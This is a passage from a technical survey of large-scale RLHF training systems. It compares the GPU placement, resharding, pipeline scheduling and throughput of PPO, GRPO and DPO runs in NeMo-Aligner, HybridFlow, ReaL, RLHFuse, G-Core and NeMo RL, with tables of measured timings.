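Interleaving helped small models a little by freeing memory for larger batches. With big models, ZeRO stage 3 had already removed the duplicate copies, so interleaving freed no more memory. The variant that also separates policy and critic was 71 per cent faster than co-location at 65 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, because it kept more of the traffic inside a node, but it was 43 per cent slower at 7 billion parameters.

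Disaggregation made the largest difference. In the 128-GPU run, Xiao and colleagues used 24 GPUs for generation, running three copies of the policy, each within one node. Throughput rose to 12.4 times the baseline, which they report as a gain of 11×. For the 33-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, generation fell from 93 per cent of each step to 56 per cent. The disaggregated runs also replaced ZeRO with tensor parallelism from Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, so placement wasn't the only change.

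They also compared interleaving with trlX, which puts the whole reward model on a single GPU while the others wait for its scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, trlX handled 8.87 answers per second, while interleaving handled 109.18. In another test, they added eight older V100 GPUs to a node of eight A100s to run the reference and reward models for a 33-billion-parameter policy. This raised throughput by only 14 per cent, but co-location couldn't easily have used the V100s at all.

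The 11× gain partly reflects a very slow baseline. Yao and colleagues' figures for DeepSpeed-Chat imply about 4.9 answers per second for a 66-billion-parameter policy on 64 A100s, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured 0.55 with the same software and text length on twice as many GPUs. Different settings may explain some of the gap, but the most obvious difference is that Yao and colleagues used a 350-million-parameter reward model, while Xiao and colleagues ran four models of 65 billion parameters each, which left far less memory for large batches. Developers who kept the critic and reward model small, as OpenAI had, would probably have gained much less from disaggregation.

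## 2024: PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model with 1,008 GPUs

In 2024, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA used the NeMo-Aligner toolkit to run PPO on Llama 3.1 405B with 1,008 H100s. The critic and the reward model were the same size as the policy. Each step produced 128 answers and took 164.6 seconds, with 85 per cent of that time spent generating text and 3 per cent training the policy. The model was too big for one of the optimisations that made the toolkit fast at 70 billion parameters.

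### Two jobs for four models

The simplest way to run PPO's four models is as four separate programs, each with its own GPUs. Shen and colleagues used two programs, or jobs: one for the policy and the reference model, which take turns on the GPUs by swapping weights through CPU memory, and one for the critic and the reward model, which do the same. The two jobs communicate over the network and can even run on different clusters. One step goes roughly like this:

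1. The policy job writes answers in small groups. When a group is finished, the job sends it to the critic job and starts the next group without waiting for a reply.
2. The critic job runs the reward model and the critic on each group. It returns one score per answer and one predicted value per token.
3. The policy job computes the probability of every token under the policy, swaps in the reference weights and computes the probabilities again.
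4. From the scores, values and probabilities, the policy job works out the penalised rewards and the advantages. It sends the critic job the data for training the critic.
5. Both jobs train at the same time, each on its own GPUs.
6. The policy job loads its new weights into the software that generates text, and the next step begins.

Because requests between the jobs are asynchronous (the sender carries on working), the time for scoring mostly disappears behind the time for generation. This works only if the two jobs have suitable numbers of GPUs. Shen and colleagues sized them by two conditions, in which each $T$ is the time a task takes:

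$$T_{\text{reward model}} + T_{\text{critic}} \approx T_{\text{generation}} + T_{\text{reference}}$$

$$T_{\text{critic training}} \le T_{\text{policy training}} + T_{\text{engine update}}$$

Under the approximate equality, the critic job scores answers about as fast as the policy job produces them. If the critic job had too few GPUs, it would hold up the policy job, and if it had too many, its GPUs would sit idle. Under the inequality, the critic finishes training by the time new answers arrive.

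The critic job can use fewer nodes than the policy job because it never generates text. Both jobs had the same number of nodes in the first timings, which Shen (2024) published with the code in May 2024 in *add trt_llm support*. In the later runs, the critic job had half as many nodes as the policy job. With 70-billion-parameter models, the policy job then waited between 0.01 and 1.7 seconds per step for the critic. The wait was longest in the largest run, where generation had sped up the most.

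### Keeping the inference engine up to date

Unoptimised generation can take up to 90 per cent of a PPO step, according to Shen. The forward-pass code that NVIDIA's software uses in training is poorly suited to generation, because NVIDIA optimised it for heavy arithmetic on many tokens at once. Generation does so little arithmetic per token that even the delay in starting each small GPU operation matters.

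NeMo-Aligner therefore generates with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, which compiles a model into an "engine" of fused GPU operations. Compiling is slow and PPO changes the weights at every step, so the toolkit compiles the engine once, at the start of the run, and afterwards overwrites its weights, which is called a refit. Refitting took 2 to 4 seconds per step with 70-billion-parameter models.

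The engine, which has its own copy of the weights, stays in GPU memory while the policy trains. To make room for it, the toolkit recomputes activations. Users can instead unload the engine before training, but NVIDIA's user guide for the toolkit, *Model Alignment by RLHF*, advises against this because reloading takes time.

Like DeepSpeed-Chat's hybrid engine, the toolkit can also reshard the policy (divide its weights differently) between training and generation. For training, Shen and colleagues split each layer of the 70-billion-parameter policy across eight GPUs and used eight pipeline stages, so one copy occupied eight nodes. For generation, each node collects the whole model and splits it across its eight GPUs by tensor parallelism, which puts 17.5 GB of weights on each GPU. The eight nodes then generate with eight copies instead of one, and no token has to pass between nodes.

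Answers differ in length, so some copies finish before others. An optional worker pool balances the load with a shared queue of prompts on one of the policy job's machines. Each copy takes the next prompts from the queue when it finishes a group, so copies whose answers are short process more prompts.

Shen and colleagues tested these parts by removing one at a time from a PPO run on Llama 3 70B. The critic also had 70 billion parameters. The policy job used eight nodes and the critic job used four, and each step produced 128 answers.

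| Removed | Seconds per step | Relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.7 | 1 |
| Inference engine | 372.2 | 6.93 |
| Resharding | 207.6 | 3.87 |
| Refit | 169.0 | 3.15 |
| Asynchronous requests | 82.8 | 1.54 |

Compiling a new engine instead of refitting the existing one added 115 seconds to every step. Asynchronous requests saved the policy job a 29-second wait for scoring.

The factor of 6.93 overstates what TensorRT-LLM itself contributes. Resharding works only with the engine switched on, so the run without the engine presumably lost resharding as well. That run took 1.8 times as long as the run that lacked only resharding. Much of the gain that Shen and colleagues credit to TensorRT-LLM therefore probably comes from resharding, which lets generation run within single nodes.

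The worker pool made no meaningful difference. With 128 answers per step, each copy had only two groups of eight to generate, which left little to redistribute. Running the queue took more time than it saved. Shen and colleagues expect the pool to help with larger batches but give no measurements.

### How the batch limits scaling

The same group size explains most of the toolkit's scaling at 70 billion parameters. The table below gives the times that Shen and colleagues report, in seconds, and the numbers of copies and groups calculated from the layouts they list.

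| Nodes (policy + critic) | GPUs | Answers per step | Copies generating | Groups per copy | Generation | Training | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 4 | 96 | 128 | 8 | 2 groups of 8 | 35.8 | 8.5 | 53.7 |
| 16 + 8 | 192 | 128 | 16 | 1 group of 8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 29.8 |
| 16 + 8 | 192 | 1,024 | 16 | 8 groups of 8 | 131.3 | 38.8 | 190.4 |
| 32 + 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 32 | 4 groups of 8 | 71.7 | 22.2 | 106.8 |
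| 64 + 32 | 768 | 1,024 | 64 | 1 group of 16 | 29.9 | 14.1 | 56.9 |

In the first four rows, a group of eight answers takes between 16 and 18 seconds, regardless of the number of GPUs. Adding nodes helps because each copy has fewer groups to write. With 128 answers, it stops helping at 16 policy nodes, where each copy has only one group. On 32 nodes, each copy would write four answers instead of eight but finish hardly any sooner, because the time depends mainly on reading the weights. Shen and colleagues did not go beyond 192 GPUs at this batch size because there was too little work to divide among more.

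With 1,024 answers they could scale to 768 GPUs. Using four times as many GPUs made the whole step 3.35 times as fast, which is 84 per cent of linear scaling. Generation became 4.39 times as fast, more than the increase in GPUs. The toolkit shards the optimiser state across the copies of the policy, so with eight copies in training instead of two, each GPU had more free memory and could generate in groups of 16. One group of 16 took 29.9 seconds, while two groups of eight would have taken about 35. The saving may have been limited because a copy with a single group must wait for its longest answer, and the step must wait for the longest of all 1,024.

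Training sped up less, by a factor of 2.75. NVIDIA says each update used 128 answers, so each copy had 64 answers on the smallest of these set-ups and 16 on the largest. Shen and colleagues attribute the weaker scaling to the pipeline bubble, which takes up a larger share of the time when each copy has fewer micro-batches. The formula for eight stages supports this explanation, since it predicts a speed-up of 71/23, or 3.1, if a micro-batch is one answer.

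Increasing the batch size would relieve both problems, but it would also affect learning, because the batch size determines how many answers the policy generates before its weights change. A batch size that runs efficiently on the hardware may not train the model well. Shen and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for the one 70-billion-parameter model they trained and released.

### The 405-billion-parameter run

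For Llama 3.1 405B, the policy job had 84 nodes and the critic job 42. Both used eight GPUs per layer and 21 pipeline stages, so one copy of a model took up 168 GPUs. There were four copies of the policy, on 672 GPUs, and two of the critic, on 336. The average answer had 916 tokens, and a step broke down as follows:

| Stage | Seconds | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 140.1 | 85% |
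| Token probabilities | 17.2 | 10% |
| Training | 5.6 | 3% |
| Refit of the engine | 0.7 | under 1% |
| Waiting for the critic | 0.3 | under 1% |

The 128 answers total about 117,000 tokens. Over 140.1 seconds, that is about 840 tokens per second for the whole policy job, or 1.2 per GPU. The 70-billion-parameter policy generated about 20 per GPU, if its answers had the average length of 351 tokens that Shen and colleagues give. The larger model has 5.8 times as many weights to read, but its generation was 16 times as slow per GPU.

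Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Shen and colleagues had to turn off resharding. Splitting the 810 GB of weights across a single eight-GPU node would have put 101 GB on each 80 GB GPU, so they generated through all 21 stages of the training pipeline instead.

A pipeline is a bad arrangement for generation because each token in an answer depends on the one before. A group of answers has to pass through all 21 stages before it can return to stage 1 for the next token. While the group is in one stage, the other 20 can only work on other groups. The four copies shared 128 answers, so each had 32. The layout list gives a micro-batch of 16 for this run, and NVIDIA confirms that the same column gives the generation group size for the 768-GPU run. Each copy therefore had two groups for 21 stages. Even with both groups in the pipeline together, at most two stages per copy could be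 busy, or 64 of the 672 GPUs in total.

The real number may have been 32. In the 70-billion-parameter test without resharding, generation took more than five times as long, if all of the extra time went into generation. The software seems to have finished one group before starting the next. The single copy of the model had eight stages and 16 groups to process, so running the groups close behind one another would have kept every stage busy and lost little time.

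The pipeline also does not shorten the time per token. Each GPU holds 4.8 GB of weights, which an H100 can read in 1.4 milliseconds, but the 21 stages read their weights one after another, so a token takes at least 30 milliseconds. Eight GPUs would take the same time to read all 810 GB if they had room for it, so the other 160 GPUs in each copy add memory without reducing the time per token. An average answer therefore takes at least 28 seconds and two groups in succession at least 55, and every group runs until its longest answer ends. The rest of the 140 seconds presumably went on those longer answers, passing data between nodes and software delays.

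A copy spread over two nodes, with each layer split across 16 GPUs, could in principle produce a token in half that time, and the policy job had room for 42 such copies. But the GPUs in each copy would have had to exchange data between nodes in every layer, which is slow, and the toolkit's switch didn't support this layout. Shen and colleagues identify pipeline generation as the bottleneck and leave improving it to future work.

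The timings of the other stages are consistent with this. The refit was faster than at 70 billion parameters, probably because the engine used the training layout, so no GPU had to collect weights from elsewhere. Computing the token probabilities took three times as long as training, even though a forward pass needs only about a third of the arithmetic. The forward passes may have used fewer, larger micro-batches, which would leave more of the 21-stage pipeline idle.

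Training was short but inefficient. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the policy's GPUs each performed about 76 trillion useful operations per second, or 8 per cent of an H100's peak. This counts only answer tokens, and including prompt tokens would raise the figure. During generation, the figure was about 1 trillion, a thousandth of the peak.

The run used more GPUs than it needed for memory. The four models need about 14.6 TB, and 1,008 GPUs have 80 TB. For its slice of the model, each policy GPU holds the weights, the engine's copy of them, the gradients and a quarter of the optimiser state. Together these take about 22 GB, before activations and the KV cache.

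The critic job may have been larger than necessary. Its work resembles the policy job's scoring and training, which took 23 seconds on twice as many GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, the critic job would have taken about 46 seconds and left its 336 GPUs idle for about 70 per cent of the step. This split is far from the balance Shen and colleagues recommend, and a single copy of the critic on 21 nodes might have been fast enough.

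Even so, a company that could pre-train a 405-billion-parameter model in 2024 had enough compute to run PPO on it. One pass over 31,000 prompts, the number OpenAI had for InstructGPT's PPO stage, would take 243 steps. At 164.6 seconds each, that is 11 hours, or about 11,200 GPU-hours. A longer run or several failed attempts would multiply that figure.

The run does not show whether PPO improved the model. Shen and colleagues report no quality score for the 405-billion-parameter policy. They started from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, so even a good score would have needed careful comparison with the starting model. They averaged the times over five steps, excluding a first step that included compiling the engine. Five steps are too few to show whether training stays stable or how the length of the answers changes, and that length largely determines the cost. All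 the speed comparisons are with reduced versions of the same toolkit, not with DeepSpeed-Chat or OpenRLHF.

The evidence on quality comes from the 70-billion-parameter model. PPO raised its score from 7.96 to 8.13 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 Turbo graded out of 10. That gain of 0.17 is modest, because elsewhere in the paper Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 as noise.

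### NeMo RL

On 15 May 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was no longer actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner and recommended a new library, NeMo RL. It archived the old code that November. Like OpenRLHF, NeMo RL uses Ray and, according to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, generates with vLLM. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had used NeMo RL to post-train its Nemotron 3 Super model.

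NeMo RL still supports PPO with a critic, but the large-model timings in NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmarks for version 0.6, are for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. The page covers two models above 200 billion parameters, both of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, while Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. Each step had 512 answers. In these runs generation and training took turns, with 16-bit weights:

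| Model | GPUs | Average length (tokens) | GPUs per generating copy | Seconds per step | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 256 H100 | 701 | 32 | 134 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 512 H100 | 697 | 32 | 111 | 7.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 128 GB200 | 711 | 32 | 108 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 256 GB200 | 700 | 32 | 98.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 H100 | 5,698 | 16 | 395 | 58.9 |
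| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 5,713 | 16 | 312 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64 GB200 | 5,709 | 8 | 286 | 163 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 GB200 | 5,693 | 8 | 345 | 67.4 |

The GB200 is a later NVIDIA system that connects up to 72 GPUs with NVLink. Over the whole step and across all 1,008 GPUs, the 405-billion-parameter PPO run produced 0.7 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 12.1 for DeepSeek V3 on 256 H100s. Besides better software, the DeepSeek V3 run was faster because the model needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic per token, GRPO has no critic to train, and the batch was four times as large.

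Batch size limited scaling here too. With twice as many H100s, steps were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, since each generating copy had half as many answers to generate. On GB200s, doubling the GPUs for Qwen3-235B made the step a fifth slower. Training on answers from one update earlier, which lets generation and training overlap, cut the step time for DeepSeek V3 on 512 H100s from 111 seconds to 64.1. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* also lists a run of DeepSeek V3 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at 974 seconds per step on 512 H100s. It also gives 974 as the average length, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

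None of these runs uses pipeline parallelism for generation. DeepSeek V3's 16-bit weights take 1.3 TB, slightly more than two H100 nodes can hold, so NVIDIA splits every layer across 32 GPUs in four nodes, despite the slower links between nodes. With 8-bit weights, a copy of the model needs only 16 GPUs, and the overlapped step on 512 H100s takes 59.2 seconds.

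## 2024–2025: Changing the model's layout between generating and training

NeMo-Aligner could reshard a 70-billion-parameter policy but not Llama 3.1 405B. Without resharding, a PPO step on the 70-billion-parameter model took 3.87 times as long. Like DeepSpeed-Chat, NeMo-Aligner offered only one kind of layout switch, and only for the policy. Systems published in 2024 and 2025 reduced the overhead of switching, extended it to the other models and changed the order in which the GPUs do their work.

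### Why one layout can't suit both stages

One training copy of a 13-billion-parameter policy takes 208 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, too much for two 80 GB GPUs. Split across four, it takes 52 GB on each and leaves room for activations, so eight GPUs can train two copies. For generation, the weights take only 26 GB. Two GPUs can hold them even with the optimiser state still in memory, so the same eight GPUs can generate answers with four copies.

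When each copy of the model is spread across fewer GPUs, fewer GPUs exchange results in every layer, and each multiplies larger matrices. But each GPU also reads 13 GB of weights per token instead of 6.5 GB, so the change helps only if every copy generates many answers at once. Sheng and colleagues measured the effect on 16 A100s with 1,024 prompts per step and a training layout that split each layer across eight GPUs. Generation was slowest when it used the same split. Splitting layers across two GPUs cut generation time by 60 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and splitting them across four cut it by 36 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model. Using even fewer GPUs per copy brought no further gain, which they attribute to the larger KV cache on each GPU.

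Pipelines add to the conflict, since they suit training much better than generation.

### Reusing the weights already on each GPU

HybridFlow, a framework by Sheng and colleagues, keeps the policy on the same GPUs for generation and training but changes which part of the weights each GPU holds. In the 13-billion-parameter example, every weight matrix is split into quarters A, B, C and D. During training, GPUs 1 to 4 hold A, B, C and D respectively, and GPUs 5 to 8 hold a second copy in the same order.

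| GPU | Training | Generation, ordinary grouping | Generation, HybridFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | B | C, D | A, B |
| 3 | C | A, B | C, D |
| 4 | D | C, D | C, D |

In the ordinary grouping, neighbouring GPUs share a generating copy, so GPU 1 takes the first half of the weights (A and B) and GPU 2 takes the second half (C and D). GPU 2 doesn't use B during generation but must keep it for training. The same is true of GPU 3 and C. HybridFlow instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3 and GPU 2 with GPU 4. Each GPU then generates with the quarter it already holds and fetches only one more. GPUs 1 and 2 exchange A and B, while GPUs 3 and 4 exchange C and D.

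In general, let training split each layer across $t$ GPUs in $p$ pipeline stages, and let generation use $t_g$ and $p_g$. If the weights have size $M$, each GPU receives

$$\frac{M}{t_g\,p_g} - \frac{M}{t\,p}$$

which is the part it needs minus the part it already has. DeepSpeed-Chat and the ordinary grouping collect the entire model on every GPU before discarding what they don't need. The formulas of Sheng and colleagues give these amounts per GPU for the example:

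| Method | Weights received | Peak memory for weights | Weights stored twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 22.8 GB | 26 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Ordinary grouping | 19.5 GB | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| HybridFlow | 6.5 GB | 13 GB | none |

In the HybridFlow paper's tests, the system cut the time to switch between the training and generation layouts by 55 per cent on average, or 11.7 seconds. The largest saving, at 70 billion parameters, was 78 seconds, or 89 per cent, compared with OpenRLHF, which has to send the new weights to separate GPUs.

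HybridFlow also changed how programmers write the training loop. In earlier RLHF systems, every GPU ran its own program, and each model's code contained explicit instructions for exchanging data with the other models, so researchers had to edit several programs to change the algorithm. HybridFlow uses a single controller for the flow of data between models and leaves the work inside each model to the GPUs' own programs, because a single controller directing every GPU would be too slow for models with up to billions of operations. The controller issues only large commands, such as "generate answers" or "update the critic". Each command has a rule for collecting results from one model's layout and distributing them to another's, and the data moves directly between GPUs.

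PPO takes eight lines of code in this form. Safe-RLHF, a variant with an extra model that scores safety, needs five more lines. ReMax has no critic, so the programmer deletes the critic's lines and adds another generation call. The developers released the code as verl.

### Searching for a layout

HybridFlow's engine reshards only the policy, and only on the GPUs the policy already occupies. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) removed both restrictions. Its system, ReaL, treats a PPO step as six tasks: the policy generates answers, the reference model, reward model and critic each process them, and the policy and critic each train. An execution plan assigns each task a set of GPUs and specifies the number of pipeline stages, model copies, micro-batches and GPUs per layer. The plan also lists the transfers of weights and data between tasks, including any weights moved to CPU memory.

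On 64 GPUs, each task has over 500 options, which makes more than $10^{16}$ plans. Trying out a single plan takes minutes, so ReaL estimates its speed instead:

1. It times the forward pass, backward pass and communication of single layers at several batch sizes. The layers of a language model are nearly identical, so this takes under four minutes per model.
2. It adds up these times for each task, and estimates transfers from the amount of data and the bandwidth.
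3. It simulates the whole step. A task starts when its inputs are ready and its GPUs are free, so tasks on separate GPUs can overlap.
4. It estimates the peak memory on every GPU. If a plan wouldn't fit, ReaL multiplies its estimated time by a large number.

One estimate takes a few hundred microseconds. The search starts from a plan that gives every task its fastest layout, ignoring memory and overlap. It then changes the GPUs and layout of one task at random and accepts the new plan with probability

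$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\kappa\,(C_{\mathrm{new}} - C_{\mathrm{old}})}\big)$$

where $C$ is the estimated cost and $\kappa$ sets how strictly the search rejects slower plans. It always accepts a faster plan and sometimes a slower one, which helps it leave plans that no single change can improve. When time runs out, ReaL uses the fastest plan it has found. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for exploring sets too large to list.

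The estimates were within 25 per cent of the real times and ranked the plans correctly. On eight GPUs, where Mei and colleagues could check every plan, the search reached 95 per cent of the best speed in five seconds and found the best plan within ten minutes.

The table shows the plan ReaL chose for a 70-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter critic and reward model on 128 H100s. It compares this plan with a fixed layout of the kind used in pre-training, which uses eight GPUs per layer, four stages and four copies for every task.

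| Task | ReaL: GPUs per layer × stages × copies | ReaL, seconds | Fixed layout, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates | 2 × 4 × 16 | 185.1 | 241.8 |
| Reward model scores | 1 × 8 × 16 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| Reference model | 1 × 8 × 16 | 35.6 | 63.5 |
| Critic predicts | 1 × 8 × 16 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| Critic trains | 8 × 4 × 4 | 20.8 | 35.7 |
| Policy trains | 2 × 16 × 4 | 108.0 | 163.4 |
| Whole step | | 383.1 | 546.8 |

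For generation, each copy of the policy spans eight GPUs, each holding 17.5 GB of weights. For training, each copy spans 32 GPUs, so the weights take 4.4 GB per GPU and the full training state takes 35 GB per GPU. The six tasks add up to 361 seconds, so moving weights and data can have taken at most 22 seconds.

The generating copies still form pipelines, which worked badly for Llama 3.1 405B, but these pipelines have only four stages, compared with 21 in that run, and more answers to fill them. With a batch of 4,096, the size Mei and colleagues used with 70-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, each copy generates 256 answers, compared with 32 in the 405-billion-parameter run.

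ReaL trained a policy and a critic of 7 billion parameters each at the same time, one per node. Each model took slightly longer than it would have on both nodes, but training both took about 28 seconds instead of 49.

### How the baseline affects the speed-up

Sheng and colleagues tested HybridFlow on up to 128 A100s with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. All four PPO models had the same size in the main comparison. HybridFlow's gains in PPO throughput were:

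| Baseline | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67× | 7.84× |
| OpenRLHF | 3.25× | 5.93× |
| NeMo-Aligner | 12.52× | 20.57× |

The figure of 20.57× is due more to the slow baseline than to resharding. The baseline, NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0, generated text without a KV cache, so it had to process the whole text again for every new token. Mei and colleagues compared ReaL with version 0.4.0, to which NVIDIA had added the much faster TensorRT-LLM engine, and with DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl. They used Llama 3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 16 to 128 H100s, and their largest speed-up over any of the four systems was 3.58×. They ran verl with FSDP for training, although Sheng and colleagues had built their resharding on Megatron, so verl may not have been running at its fastest.

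ReaL's comparison with the fixed layout is more informative because both ran in the same software. The searched plans were 54 per cent faster on average with texts of 2,048 tokens, and 81 per cent faster with texts of 8,192. Mei and colleagues also tested DPO, ReMax and GRPO, with an average gain of 87 per cent. GRPO gained less than ReMax because it generates several answers per prompt, which made the batch eight times as large and kept the GPUs busier under either layout.

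Both groups forced all answers to the same length, so their tests leave out the time GPUs spend waiting for the longest answer. Neither group tested a model larger than 70 billion parameters, and all the models were dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Mei and colleagues couldn't fit a critic larger than 13 billion parameters beside the 70-billion-parameter policy. They blame Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, whose output probabilities alone took about 250 GB.

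HybridFlow's formula suggests that resharding could have let the Llama 3.1 405B PPO run generate all 128 answers at once, instead of in two groups per copy. The run trained each copy of the policy with eight GPUs per layer and 21 stages. For generation, HybridFlow's grouping would allow copies with three stages on 24 GPUs, with 34 GB of weights per GPU. The policy's 672 GPUs could then have held 28 copies. Each token would still have taken at least 30 milliseconds, because the three stages read the weights one after another.

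### Scoring before the last answer is finished

In *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the time spent waiting for the longest answers, which tests with equal-length answers leave out. In a million chatbot conversations, they found that, for each model, one answer in a thousand was more than ten times as long as the median. They say that almost every step will contain such an answer, though the chance depends on the number of answers per step and is 63 per cent with 1,000 and 98 per cent with 4,096. When they ran RLHF on an internal model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the long answers took up more than half of the generation time.

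RLHFuse counts the unfinished answers on each copy of the model that is generating. When few remain, it moves them to a small number of copies reserved for long answers. The freed GPUs then run the reference model, the reward model and the critic on the completed answers. This doesn't alter the training data, because the score of one answer doesn't depend on the others. RLHFuse still waits for every answer before it trains, because the short answers finish first and each PPO update needs a similar mix of data.

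RLHFuse also fills pipeline bubbles during training. When a pipeline has as many stages as micro-batches, its GPUs are idle about half the time, and Zhong and colleagues say this is common for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The policy and the critic train independently, so RLHFuse trains both on the same GPUs, with their pipelines running in opposite directions. The GPUs with the policy's first stage also hold the critic's last stage. After their first forward passes for the policy, these GPUs would normally wait for gradients to come back through the pipeline, but now they process the critic's micro-batches during that gap. Near the middle of the pipeline, both models need the GPUs at the same time, so a scheduling algorithm chooses an order that limits idle time and activation memory.

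Zhong and colleagues report up to 3.7 times the throughput of existing systems. The benefit of each technique depends on where a run spends its time. In the 405-billion-parameter PPO run, generation took 85 per cent of the step and training took 3 per cent, so filling the pipeline bubbles in training would have saved almost nothing. GRPO has no critic, so it has no second pipeline to fill the bubbles. Overlapping the stages also raises peak memory, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), because the weights, caches and activations of several stages may be on the GPUs together.

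Researchers have continued to work on the problem of long answers. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues overlap the stages of a PPO step by streaming output from one model to the next. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) proposes changing how many GPUs each layer is split across. Using more GPUs per layer makes sense late in generation, when a copy of the model with few answers left spends most of its time reading weights, because more GPUs can read them faster.

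### Colocated or disaggregated

HybridFlow and RLHFuse mostly run all stages on one pool of GPUs. The alternative is to give each model or stage its own GPUs.

| | Colocated | Disaggregated |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | Low while every task can use all the GPUs; a few long answers can hold up the whole pool | Groups wait for one another, unless generation and training overlap |
| Memory | All the models compete for the same GPUs, so some weights may have to move to CPU memory | Each group holds fewer models, but a separate generating group needs its own copy of the policy |
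| Traffic | Resharding among the same GPUs, plus any transfers to and from CPU memory | New weights cross the network after every round of training |

Sheng and colleagues give an example of a disaggregated layout in which the policy and the critic are on separate GPUs, and both groups of GPUs are idle for a third of the time. They also report that sending the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter policy from the training GPUs to the generation GPUs can take up to 36 per cent of an iteration.

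They also compared placements within HybridFlow, so the software was the same throughout. From 16 to 64 A100s, colocating all four models was fastest. On larger clusters, the fixed batch left each GPU with too little work, and splitting the models across separate groups of GPUs began to be faster. For 34-billion-parameter models on 96 and 128 GPUs, the best placement was NeMo-Aligner's, which puts the policy and reference model on half the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other half. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, the best placement separated all four, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models.

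Xiao and colleagues had reported large gains from separating the models, but they also used different training software and overlapping stages. HybridFlow's results suggest that separation alone explains little of those gains.

The best placement can also change with the sizes of the models. With a 13-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter critic and reward model, colocation was on average 45 per cent faster than the other placements on up to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, HybridFlow's planner assigned half the GPUs to the critic alone and the rest to the other three models. The planner compares simulated running times for all 15 ways of grouping four models, which takes up to half an hour.

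### Reward models that write text

A generative reward model writes out a judgement, often with its reasoning, and the trainer extracts the score from the text. Scoring therefore requires a second round of generation, with its own KV cache and long answers. *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Tencent built for such models and used to train models for WeChat.

Colocation works well at first. After the policy has generated its answers, G-Core moves the policy to CPU memory and loads the reward model. Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model takes 30 to 60 seconds, which is short compared with the tens of minutes that generation and training take.

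Dynamic sampling increases the time spent on swaps. The trainer discards any prompt for which the policy got every answer right or every answer wrong, and samples new ones until the batch is full. Each extra round needs both the policy and the reward model. If a quarter of the prompts are kept, filling the batch takes about four rounds and eight swaps, or 4 to 8 minutes. As the policy improves, fewer prompts are kept and the number of rounds rises. The GPUs also have to wait for the longest answer in every round.

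G-Core therefore uses both placements within one step. During generation and scoring, the policy and the reward model have separate GPUs and stay in memory, so a new round can start immediately. For the remaining forward passes and training, all the GPUs form one colocated pool.

The number of GPUs each model needs can change during a run, because policies trained on reasoning tasks tend to write longer answers over time and the reward model's judgements may also change in length. A plan made before training can't allow for this, and Mei and colleagues list varying answer lengths among the limitations of ReaL. G-Core starts with a simple rule, such as dividing the GPUs according to how many parameters each model uses per token. It then monitors how busy the GPUs are and gradually moves some from the less busy model to the busier one.

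Wu and colleagues also object to HybridFlow's single controller. If images pass through the controller, a batch of 1,024 samples with 32 high-resolution images each takes at least 768 GB of its memory. G-Core instead uses several controllers, each handling part of the data. Wu and colleagues say they have run G-Core on more than 512 GPUs in production, but they publish no timings, so it is unclear how much time moving GPUs between models saves.

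## 2024–2025: Which preference methods the largest open models used

NVIDIA ran PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model in 2024, and systems such as HybridFlow and ReaL made smaller runs much faster. Even so, preference training for Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA), Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) and Tülu 3 405B (the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2) used DPO or variants of it, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used GRPO. Both methods need much less memory and compute than PPO in theory, but the developers also gave other reasons for choosing them.

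### What each method costs at 405 billion parameters

Suppose every model has $N$ = 405 billion parameters and needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter if it is being trained, or 2 if it is frozen. The forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token. The backward pass takes about $4N$, because the GPUs compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token.

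| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory | Operations per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 14.6 TB | $20N$ |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 8.1 TB | $12N$ |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 7.3 TB | $8N$ |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | Policy | None | 6.5 TB | $8N$ |

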